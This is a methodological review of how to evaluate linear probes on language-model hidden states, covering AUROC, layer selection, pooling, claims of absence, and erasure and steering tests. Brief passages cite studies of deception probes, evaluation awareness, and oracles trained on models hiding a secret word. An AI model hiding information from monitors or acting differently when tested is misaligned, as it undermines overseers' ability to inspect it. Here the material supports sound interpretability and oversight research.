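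Thresholds often transfer less well than rankings. Mishra and colleagues found that a threshold tuned on one style of medical writing did not carry over to another, even where the AUROC did. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that detect violations of written rules. Reusing one threshold across domains, with the aim of detecting 95% of violations, raised false-alarm rates to between 77% and 94%.

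### AUROC and the distance between classes

Suppose the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and let d′ be the distance between the two averages in units of that standard deviation. The score of a random positive minus that of a random negative is then normal with mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The probability that this difference is above zero is

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

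with Φ defined as before. The same assumptions give the accuracy for equally common classes and the share of positives that the reader detects at a given false-alarm rate:

| AUROC | d′ | Best accuracy | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 1.00 | 69% | 26% | 9% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 82% | 57% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 95% | 95% | 83% |

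A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 therefore gets almost one example in five wrong at its best threshold. Near 1, AUROC hardly changes as distance increases. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* estimated distances of about 8 to 40 between sentences with different demographic terms, and all of these distances give an AUROC that equals 1 to many decimal places.

Real scores may not be normally distributed, and the same AUROC can then come from conclusive evidence in some examples instead of weak evidence in all of them. Suppose only 30% of the texts in each class mention a person's gender, and a reader identifies it perfectly in those texts but guesses in the rest. Given one text from each class, the reader ranks them correctly whenever at least one mentions gender, which has probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and half the time otherwise. Its AUROC is therefore 0.51 + 0.49/2, or about 0.76. At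 a false-alarm rate of 1%, this reader detects at least 30% of the positives, while the reader in the table's first row detects 9%.

### A cue alone can reach any score

Consider a reader that detects a cue, such as a list of answer options, and knows nothing of the concept. The cue appears in 90% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones. The reader gives a score of 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it isn't. In a random pair, the positive has the cue and the negative lacks it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The opposite happens with probability 0.01, and the remaining 0.18 of pairs are ties. The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. In general, if the cue appears in a share p of positives and q of negatives, then

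AUROC = ½ + (p − q)/2

Compare this with a reader that responds only to the concept and has d′ = 1.81:

| Test set | Positives with cue | Negatives with cue | Cue reader | Concept reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cue independent of the label | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Cue reversed | 10% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

No AUROC cut-off on the ordinary test set can separate these two readers, because both score 0.90. A cut-off of 0.95 would exclude both, but a reader using a cue found in 99% of positives and 1% of negatives would still pass with 0.99. A larger test set from the same source would only make the estimate of 0.90 more precise.

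Sadhu and colleagues found a case of this kind. In their main dataset, each example combines a written rule with a scenario, and the label records whether the scenario complies with the rule. A difference of means on a small Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.952. But deleting the rule or substituting another left detection accuracy unchanged, so the probe was judging the scenario alone. On other compliance benchmarks, they compared the probe with a classifier that saw only the words of the text and not the rule:

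| Benchmark | Words only | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 |
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 |

The probe beat the word classifier on IFEval but not on AIReg-Bench, so its AUROC on IFEval, though lower, is better evidence of information beyond vocabulary. A cut-off of 0.90 would still reject the probe on IFEval and accept it on AIReg-Bench.

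Other probes have also scored well below 0.5, as the city probe did on negated statements. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) set the orientation of its probe by comparing two benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, with ordinary conversations. On another benchmark, MASK, the probe's AUROC in one model was about 0.3 when it read the average over all tokens. The paper concludes that the separation is real but that its sign depends on the benchmark. The probe would produce this result if it detected a cue that is reversed on MASK, but should not if it detected a general representation of being tested.

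### How uncertain an AUROC is

Hanley and McNeil give an approximate standard error for an AUROC of A:

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₊n₋)

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Here Q₁ approximates the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. The formula includes them because pairs share examples. With 25 positives and 25 negatives there are 625 pairs, but only 50 independent scores.

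An AUROC of 0.90 on such a test set has a standard error of about 0.046 and a 95% interval from 0.81 to 0.99. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many examples. Comparing two readers can take even more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, each reader needs 176 positives and 176 negatives if the two are tested on separate examples, and fewer if they are tested on the same ones.

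The formula assumes that the examples are independent draws from the population the claim is about. The sampling unit is the prompt if the claim is about new prompts in familiar templates, but it is the template if the claim is about new templates, because prompts in one template share whatever makes that template easy or hard.

Suppose a reader's true AUROC averages 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between them. Researchers test ten templates, each with 50 positives and 50 negatives. If they treat the 1,000 prompts as independent, they get a standard error of about 0.010. But if they use the average of the ten AUROCs to estimate performance on new templates, its standard error is about 0.027. Adding prompts to the same ten templates could lower this only to 0.08/√10, or about 0.025, so they need more templates to reduce it further. They cannot estimate this error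 from a single test template.

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) probed diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly revising a partly masked sequence, to distinguish programs that pass their tests from programs that fail. In one comparison, to which only 19 programming problems contributed, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and a measure of the model's confidence had 0.838. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole problems, but counted a problem once even when they drew it several times. With 19 problems, this error makes the confidence intervals roughly a quarter too narrow. They acknowledge the error and make no claims of statistical significance.

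### Reporting the best of many layers

Suppose a label can't be read from any of a model's 32 layers, so the true AUROC is 0.5 at every layer. With 25 positives and 25 negatives, each layer's measured AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.082. If the layers were independent, the best of the 32 scores would average 0.67. Trying five token positions and three types of probe at each layer would give 480 scores, and if these were also independent, the best would average about 0.75. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so the best score is inflated less in practice.

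Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer by its test score, rather than by its score on separate validation data, raised the result by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer scored higher than the output layer under test selection but lower under validation selection. Luck on the test set accounts for only part of the 0.034, because a small validation set can also lead to a poor choice of layer.

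Recent work on language models still reports the score from the best layer. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested probes for truthful answers on about 80 answers per dataset and reported the highest score over all layers, between 0.904 and 1.000. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the scores by at most 0.02, so choosing the best layer probably explains little of these scores. Miglani and colleagues also reported the maximum over layers without a separate holdout, which they list as a limitation. When they reconstructed the scores by layer, the peak was at a different layer in five of six models.

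The AUROC values at other layers can show how fragile a peak is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.860 at the best layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, while the other 14 layers averaged only 0.53. The label may be readable at just one or two layers, or the peak may be partly luck. Testing the best layer on new examples would help distinguish these explanations.

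Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the layer using the training data alone, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does with five-fold cross-validation. Nested cross-validation repeats this choice inside every training set and tests the chosen layer on the remaining data. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this over 50 random splits. It chose layer 30 most often, but in only 16 splits, and chose layer 29 in 13. An unbiased score therefore doesn't show that one particular layer is better than the others.

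Selection does not always have a noticeable effect on AUROC. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 0.005 higher than nested cross-validation for one model and 0.026 lower for another. Both differences were within the variation between folds. But the paper compared a fixed number of dimensions with a search over ten options, which is a much milder form of selection than reporting the layer that scores best on the test set.

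Random directions are a useful baseline if they go through the same selection as the probe. In work by Sadhu and colleagues, such directions reached AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.71, depending on the benchmark. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 might be no better than a random direction, even though that score is well above 0.5.

### Combining datasets

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An AI agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only the task's identity gives every attempt that task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, as its score. The harder task accounts for 90% of the failures and 10% of the successes, as with the cue above, so the AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. Within either task, every attempt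 has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50.

An AUROC computed over several tasks or datasets at once is called pooled. If w is the share of positive–negative pairs that come from the same task, then

pooled AUROC = w · (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) · (AUROC across tasks)

In the example, w is 0.18. In the main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was below 0.0007, so how well a predictor distinguished attempts at the same task barely affected the pooled value. On 80,036 attempts, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500.

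Linear probes on the hidden states of two other models, taken after at most ten turns, had an average within-task AUROC of only about 0.51. The code repository could be identified from the same states with an AUROC of up to 1.00. For one of the models, the study had enough data to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal.

Pooling answers from different questions can raise the AUROC, as pooling tasks can. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) used a model's certainty about its tokens to predict which of its answers were correct. The AUROC was 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question and 0.801 for pairs from different questions. The pooled value was 0.799 because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

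Pooling can also give a good reader a low AUROC. Suppose that in dataset A positives score 1 and negatives 0, and in dataset B positives score 3 and negatives 2. The AUROC is 1 in each dataset. If A supplies 90% of all positives and B supplies 90% of all negatives, then 81% of pairs compare a positive from A with a negative from B, and the reader scores the negative higher in all of these. The pooled AUROC is 0.19. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods, and reports the average of the separate AUROCs instead.

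However, that average wouldn't show that no single threshold works for both A and B, so anyone who plans to use one threshold everywhere also needs the pooled value. The separate values matter more for a claim that the reader detects a concept within a given kind of material.

### Rare positives

A probe's AUROC does not depend on how common positives are, but its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, does. Suppose a deception probe detects 80% of lies and raises a false alarm on 5% of honest answers. If 1% of 10,000 answers are lies, it flags 80 of the 100 lies and 495 of the 9,900 honest answers. Only 80 of its 575 alarms are correct, so its precision is 14%. On a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest answers, its precision would be 94%.

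If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, this probe has an AUROC of 0.96. For half of its alarms to be correct while it detects 80% of the lies, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% and an AUROC of about 0.99. The acceptable precision depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed lie. As Hanley and McNeil pointed out, the AUROC doesn't account for these harms or for the real proportion of lies.

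### Cut-offs in current use

Some researchers call a concept linearly represented if a linear probe scores within about 0.02 of an MLP. Aiersilan describes truthfulness as approximately linear because the two scores differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Agarwal set the limit at 0.03 in advance. If the MLP was well trained, a small gap is good evidence that a linear probe loses little compared with that MLP on that split.

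However, the same gap means different things at different scores. If a probe's outputs are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, raising its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.62 adds 0.07 to d′, while raising it from 0.97 to 0.99 adds 0.63. On one of Aiersilan's datasets, the linear probes already scored about 0.998, so even a perfect MLP would have left a gap small enough to pass the test. A concept can also pass because the MLP performs poorly, as causation did in Agarwal's data.

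Another convention gives the layer at which a concept "emerges". Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, probed six models for the misconception behind a wrong answer to a mathematics question, and for whether an answer was correct. They used macro-F₁, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight, and defined the emergence layer as the first to reach

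chance + r · (peak − chance)

With r between 0.6 and 0.8, misconceptions emerged before correctness in all six models. With r = 0.9, the order reversed in two, because their scores for misconceptions kept rising until the last layers. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the score reached 80% of its peak above chance at layer 15 but did not peak until layer 42. The emergence layer depends on the peak score, so an improvement in late layers can move it even if all earlier scores stay the same.

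When the peak is low, noise also affects the emergence layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the score for correctness peaked at 0.575, where chance is 0.5, so the 80% level was only 0.06 above chance. Publishing the full curve with its uncertainty would let readers see whether the order depends on the chosen percentage.

A threshold is more useful if researchers set it before seeing the results, because they can't then adjust it to fit the score. Sadhu and colleagues registered a criterion in advance for beating simple baselines, and reported that their probe failed it. When they held out each of eleven datasets in turn, the probe and a word-based classifier both averaged 0.728. Without the criterion, they could easily have emphasised the one compliance dataset where the probe led by 0.783 to 0.523. A good criterion specifies the split, the baseline and the required margin, and the test set must be large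 enough to detect that margin. Agarwal, for instance, decided beforehand that differences below 0.05 would be too small to detect reliably.

A practical decision can also determine the threshold. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors that stop an agent's attempt when it seems likely to fail, leaving more of a fixed budget for other attempts. On one collection of tasks, stopping early helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. On another, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets between 2 and 10 million tokens. These thresholds apply to saving computation, not to showing that the model represents its own failure.

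## What a low score shows about absence

A near-chance score shows only that one probe, trained on particular data, failed to predict the label from particular hidden states. The model may still represent the concept at another layer or token, or in a form that the probe cannot decode. Other features stored in the same state may interfere with the concept's representation. There may also have been too few examples, or the probe may have failed to train.

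A probe can also score low because the concept is present in both classes. *Decoding the neural mechanisms of human tool use*, a brain-imaging study, gives as one explanation for chance-level decoding that a brain region may be equally engaged in both conditions. Similarly, if a language model treats both benchmark questions and chat messages as tests, a probe cannot use the model's representation of being tested to tell them apart.

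### Wrong layers and tokens

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of token matters. Two language models navigated grid mazes, reasoning in writing before each move. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points, recorded which of four directions the model then chose, and trained probes to predict this choice. They also used the Jacobian lens to find positions where the model was inclined to produce words about direction.

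In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random positions had a balanced accuracy of 0.655 at other random positions and 0.751 at positions picked with the lens. Chance is 0.25. The layer mattered less, and accuracy changed little between layers 11 and 20. Relying on the lens alone would have given a false negative, because it scored only 0.266 as a classifier of the four directions at layer 15, while a probe trained and tested on the picked positions at that layer scored 0.800.

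Researchers can also read the wrong token by accident. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a probe to look for the step after which a failed solution almost never recovers, however the model continues. On 2,289 failed solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model, the probe did not beat a rule based only on the solution's length in any of ten training runs. But for about half of the solutions, the state stored for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels were also noisy because they relied on few sampled continuations. Averaging five probes beat the rule in one of two training set-ups, so the states probably carry some information beyond length. Subhnil and colleagues limit their negative result to the probes, labels and positions they tested.

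In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) trained probes on early layers to predict whether a model would answer a logic question correctly, then tested them on late layers. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the linear probe was wrong 86.1% of the time and an MLP 83.4%. They say this rules out nonlinear recoverability, but the late layers may encode the same information differently, as they partly acknowledge. An error rate so far above 50% even suggests that information is present. Fitting new probes on the late layers would test this directly.

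### Nonlinear codes and small samples

Researchers often repeat a failed linear test with an MLP because nonlinear probes sometimes do better, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports for sentence structure in several languages. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) did this for spatial relations in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. At the last layer's end-of-text token, the MLP raised the score only from 0.066 to 0.086, while a linear classifier given only the caption's word counts scored 0.359. This makes it less likely that the token encodes the relations nonlinearly. However, the MLP did worse than logistic regression when both were given the word counts, so it was not always the better classifier in practice.

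A second test can also produce a false positive. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), MLP probes for an object's colour ranked the right answer among their top ten in 82% to 88% of cases across six models. The same probes scored 88% to 99% with randomly reassigned labels, so their success was not evidence that the models represented colour.

The size of the training set can affect whether an MLP outperforms a linear probe. When Kavuri and colleagues probed for mathematical misconceptions with 565 examples, the MLP did worse than a linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another dataset with 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 in macro-F₁. The datasets differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but a null result from an MLP trained on a few hundred examples is weak evidence against a nonlinear code.

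### Linear representation without linear accessibility

A linear probe can fail even when the model stores every feature linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a weighted sum of feature vectors,

h = Σ zⱼaⱼ

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j and aⱼ is its vector. Linear accessibility means that for each feature i there is a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ.

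A linear probe can fail to read a feature that the state determines exactly. Suppose a state has one coordinate, h = z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are yes/no features coded as 1 or 0. The four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so h determines both features. A threshold of 1.5 separates the states with z₂ from those without it, but no single threshold can do this for z₁, which is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe for z₁ has an AUROC of 0.75, while a nonlinear probe can be perfect.

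In general, a probe's score is

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), with the sum over all j ≠ i

The sum is interference from other features. Suppose there are m features, at most k are active at once with strengths between −1 and 1, and bᵢ·aᵢ = 1. If every overlap bᵢ·aⱼ (j ≠ i) is smaller than ε/k in magnitude, the interference stays below ε. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so for a fixed ε, d has to grow in proportion to k² log m to keep all the overlaps this small.

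Garg and colleagues proved that no other choice of vectors does much better. Ignoring constants, reading every feature in every allowed combination takes

- at least (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions with linear readers
- about k · log(m/k) dimensions with nonlinear readers

The proof shows that with fewer dimensions, some probe vector must overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so when those k features are active together, the interference exceeds ε. Adding a constant or a monotone activation function to the probe does not help, because neither changes the order of its scores.

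For a fixed number k of active features, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the dimension d, but far more slowly if linear readers must recover them all. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate that with a million features, 100 of them active, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096. The calculation sets unknown constants to 1, so it illustrates the gap but doesn't prove that 4,096 dimensions are too few for linear recovery.

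The bound also concerns the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers random feature vectors and one set of k active features, fixed in advance. Without noise, linear readers then recover all m features to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

For a million features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this guarantees success in 4,096 dimensions when at most 26 features are active. A researcher with a single probe also needs to read only one feature, and the bound does not imply that any particular feature is among those that fail.

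It is unclear how much interference affects real probes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran simulations with up to 500 features and tested combinations of features absent from training. Linear probes were 83% accurate, compared with 92% for a method that estimates the active features separately for each input. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, linear probes averaged 95.6% and the other method 95.8%, but those datasets did not hold out combinations for testing.

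### Two targets at one position

A low score is easier to interpret when the same kind of probe can read something else from the same hidden states. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) made such a comparison in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* to study when a model that reasons in writing settles on an answer. Just before the model writes a candidate's name, its hidden state must contain what it needs to produce that name, so an answer probe might detect the next name instead of a decision.

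Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers that play symmetrical roles. Han and colleagues kept only correctly solved puzzles. They took the hidden state immediately before the model first named a wrong candidate (a distractor), provided it had not yet named the right one. They then fitted one reader to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. Both were rank-4 bilinear readers, which score candidate k as

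sₖ = (Ux)·(Vaₖ)

where x is the normalised hidden state at layer 32, aₖ is the model's embedding of the candidate, and U and V are fitted matrices with four rows each. These are the accuracies on held-out puzzles:

| Model | Puzzles | Next mention | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 353 | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 308 | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |

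Chance is higher for the next mention because it is never the right answer, which leaves one fewer candidate. Han and colleagues subtract chance from each accuracy and call the remaining difference the emission gap, which is 0.696 for Qwen and 0.575 for Llama.

The high accuracy on the next mention shows that the hidden states and the fitting procedure were sound, but not that the reader could have found the final answer, which the model may encode differently. The same reader family did find the final answer in Qwen at other positions, but there the final answer was also the next mention. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before.

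### Planted signals and larger readers

To test whether the reader could detect a final answer before a distractor, Han and colleagues planted one. They added the right candidate's embedding to each hidden state at full strength, one tenth and about one thirtieth, and refitted the reader each time. In a separate experiment, they fitted four readers of increasing capacity, up to an MLP with 6.3 million parameters, to states from before the reasoning began. The table gives these and other controls for Qwen3.5-4B:

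| Control | Accuracy | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-mention labels shuffled | 0.144 | A reader that scores well whatever its labels | Whether the final answer is present |
| Random position in the same text | 0.204 for the next mention | A next-mention signal that is equally readable everywhere | Final-answer signals elsewhere |
| Layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 | 0.173 to 0.212 for the final answer | A strong signal for this reader at those layers | Other layers, weaker signals and other codes |
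| Planted answer | 0.975, 0.317 and 0.249 at the three doses | A reader blind to the planted direction | Native codes in other directions or forms |
| Larger readers | 0.300 to 0.959 in training, 0.157 to 0.193 held out | Too little capacity as the only obstacle before the reasoning | Positions before a distractor, other readers and more data |

The observed accuracy of 0.221 is lower than the 0.249 at the smallest dose, but the difference is only about ten puzzles out of 353. The difference from the one-tenth dose is more secure, at about 34 puzzles. Han and colleagues counted a signal as detected only if accuracy was at least three standard errors above chance, or about 0.248 here, so the smallest dose only just passed. In Llama, the observed accuracy of 0.240 fell between the results for the one-thirtieth dose (0.217) and the one-tenth dose (0.289).

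These doses measure strength only along the direction of the candidate's embedding, but the model may not encode the answer along that direction. For example, it might store the answer's position in a list, which a reader that compares the state with the candidates' embeddings could miss. Han and colleagues tested this kind of code on MMLU, using a fixed vector for each of the four option positions. The reader recovered a planted vector 88.2% of the time at one-tenth strength, but its accuracy on the natural states before any reasoning was only 26.6%, against 25% for chance. A strong code of the planted kind is therefore unlikely there, but the model could still represent the answer in some other way.

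The larger readers only memorised their training labels. Held-out accuracy stayed around chance (0.176) at every checkpoint, so stopping the training earlier would not have helped. But the model may not have worked out the answer before it started reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether an MLP would find it later, just before the first distractor.

### A reversed result and probes that failed to train

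Han and colleagues found the opposite order in Qwen3-8B on MMLU, this time with an attention reader that used all the text up to each position. They tested every reasoning position where the next option letter differed from the model's final answer. Over 467 questions at layer 22, the reader's accuracy was 0.628 above baseline for the final answer and 0.230 above baseline for the next option letter. The reader could predict the final answer even before any option letter had appeared. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the reader gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was not simply solving the questions itself.

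The model, task, positions and reader all changed, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Results for Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU at layer 19 also favoured the final answer, but Han and colleagues designed that analysis after a training check had failed. If the result holds, the reversal can occur without a change of model. The final answer may also be easier to learn because it stays the same throughout a text, while the next mention keeps changing.

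Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by using the attention reader on DecisionDepth, but the next-mention probes did not train reliably. In a check on Qwen3.5-4B, the training loss improved for only 2 of 12 probes. In Qwen3-8B, the loss ended between 1.80 and 1.91, no better than the roughly 1.79 expected from guessing, so they reported no accuracies. On the same task, the rank-4 reader had identified Qwen3.5-4B's next mention 96.6% of the time, though at selected positions and with the model's thinking mode off. A near-chance score from the attention reader could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model did not encode its next mention.

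A model trained to read another model's activations can also learn to omit a concept, even when its training succeeds. Bersia and Gaintseva trained Activation Oracles on models that were hiding a secret word. In one setting, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, but oracles trained on models hiding the word named it only 35% of the time. Linear probes could still decode the word inside those oracles, so the failure was in what the oracles reported.

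### How to word a claim of absence

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends reporting a failed intervention only as "not established" for the place, strength and outcome tested. The same wording suits a failed probe. To claim more, researchers need to know how small a signal they could have detected. With 25 positives and 25 negatives, for example, an AUROC of 0.52 is compatible with a true value as high as 0.68.

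Successful positive controls alone don't show that a low score means the concept is absent, because the controls may involve a much larger effect than the one in question. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a physiological study whose controls all passed. A calculation then showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

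*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the term "bounded absence" for a null result with a stated upper limit. One of its tests could detect effects as small as 0.335 standard deviations, and the paper concluded that any real effect was smaller than 0.4. But the 195 test items came from only 75 prompts. If items from the same prompt add no independent information, the smallest detectable effect rises by a factor of √(195/75), to about 0.54. Because this is larger than 0.4, the paper withdraws the bound at the level of prompts and says only that it did not detect an effect.

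A Bayes factor can also distinguish evidence of absence from a lack of evidence by comparing how well two hypotheses predict the data. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, another brain-imaging study, counts a factor below 1/3 as evidence for chance-level decoding and one between 1/3 and 3 as insufficient evidence. Even strong evidence that a probe performs at chance applies only to that probe and the states it reads.

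A claim of absence should therefore name the readers, the layers and positions, the data, and the smallest signal they could detect. For Han and colleagues' main result, it could read:

In 353 correctly solved DecisionDepth puzzles, rank-4 bilinear readers did not detect the final answer in Qwen3.5-4B's layer-32 state just before the first distractor. But they detected the answer's embedding when it was added at one tenth of full strength. The state could still encode the answer more weakly or in a different form.

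## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a probe that transfers to every new template and dataset could be reading a part of the hidden state that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses that part, researchers change the hidden state while the model is running and see whether the output changes. They can erase a direction from the state, push the state along a direction (steering), or replace part of the state with the matching part from a run on another prompt (swapping).

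### Erasing what a probe found

Let ŵ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Erasing its direction replaces every hidden state h with

h′ = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ

Erasure removes the direction that a linear probe reads from the model's states, so the probe gives every state the same score. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced erasure as a test of whether a model uses a property in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured how this affected its word predictions. High probe accuracy for a property did not mean that the predictions depended on it.

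Erasing any direction can do some damage, so researchers should compare the result with the effect of erasing the same number of random directions. They should also test the model on unrelated tasks. If erasing a "truth" direction also ruins the model's spelling, the damage is only weak evidence that the model uses that direction to represent truth.

*ORION* (2026) reports a preregistered test of this kind on a transformer with 88.2% accuracy. Erasing the eight dimensions that a probe read from the final layer did not change the transformer's accuracy, and erasing eight random dimensions lowered it by 0.5 percentage points. Erasing the top eight principal components lowered it by 15 points, so the test could detect an effect. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that erasing probe directions had about as little effect as erasing random ones, in networks that solve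 Sudoku and mazes. However, the measured effect of removing information can depend on the outcome chosen. When the study removed one of the network's two internal states entirely, accuracy on single maze squares hardly changed, but the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 points.

Other probes have found directions that affect the model's answers. In *H-Probes* (2026), erasing a subspace that encodes distances in a tree lowered accuracy about as much as erasing the top six principal components of the model's reasoning states. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports that erasing a truth probe's direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, while removing random features changed it on 0.7%.

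### Refitting the probe after erasure

Erasing a direction stops the original probe from working, but a new probe may still find the same information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the representation is h = (y, y), where y is the label, and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Erasing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a refitted probe can still read y. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first coordinate and does not change if it uses the second. Because the label is still available in both cases, neither result shows whether the model needs it.

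Jiang trained small networks to track the state of a sequence, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd (parity) or how many brackets are open. When Jiang erased one direction and refitted the probe, the probe's score was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. On bracket depth, the erasure still reduced a transformer's accuracy by almost a third.

For a yes/no label, erasing one direction can be enough, namely the difference between the two class averages. The averages are then equal, and, as with the XOR pattern, no refitted logistic probe can beat a constant guess on those states. In Jiang's example, this direction is (1, 1), and erasing it leaves nothing. The weights of a fitted probe usually point in a different direction.

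Jiang instead used iterative nullspace projection, which fits a probe, erases its direction, refits on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or the procedure reaches a limit. On parity and a task about reordering three objects, erasing one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the model's accuracy above chance. Erasing the whole subspace found by this procedure removed between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Erasing random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%.

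Most of these erasures were at the last of four layers, and the models had been trained to output the same label that the probe read. The output layer is close to linear, so erasing what a linear probe can read was likely to cause a large drop in accuracy. Bracket depth provides stronger evidence, because Jiang erased it from the transformer after the first layer, with three layers remaining. Removing 32 directions eliminated 83% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions.

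Erasing all the information a linear probe can read doesn't always remove what the model uses. In one run on a parity task, Jiang erased 23 directions from the last layer of a Mamba model, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. A new probe then scored 0.514, about chance, but the model still solved the task, so the answer must have survived in a nonlinear form.

The layer with the best probe may also be the wrong place to test whether the model uses what the probe reads. For bracket depth in Pythia-160M, the probe did best at layer 11, but erasing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

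### Steering and swapping

Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. Marks and Tegmark used it to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements as true. A random direction of the same length is again a natural control, and so is testing the steered model on unrelated questions, because strong steering can produce states that ordinary text never does. *The Confidence Manifold* argues that successful steering shows that a direction helps produce the output, but not how many dimensions the mechanism has. Even the first conclusion needs further evidence, because a model can respond to a change in h that never occurs in its normal operation.

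Swapping uses values that the model itself produced, and it can test a more specific prediction. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives a Llama model two prompts, one asking for three months after January and the other for one month after July. Researchers copy part of the first prompt's hidden state into the run on the second:

| Part copied from the first prompt | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Starting month (January) | February |
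| Number of months (three) | October |
| Result (April) | April |

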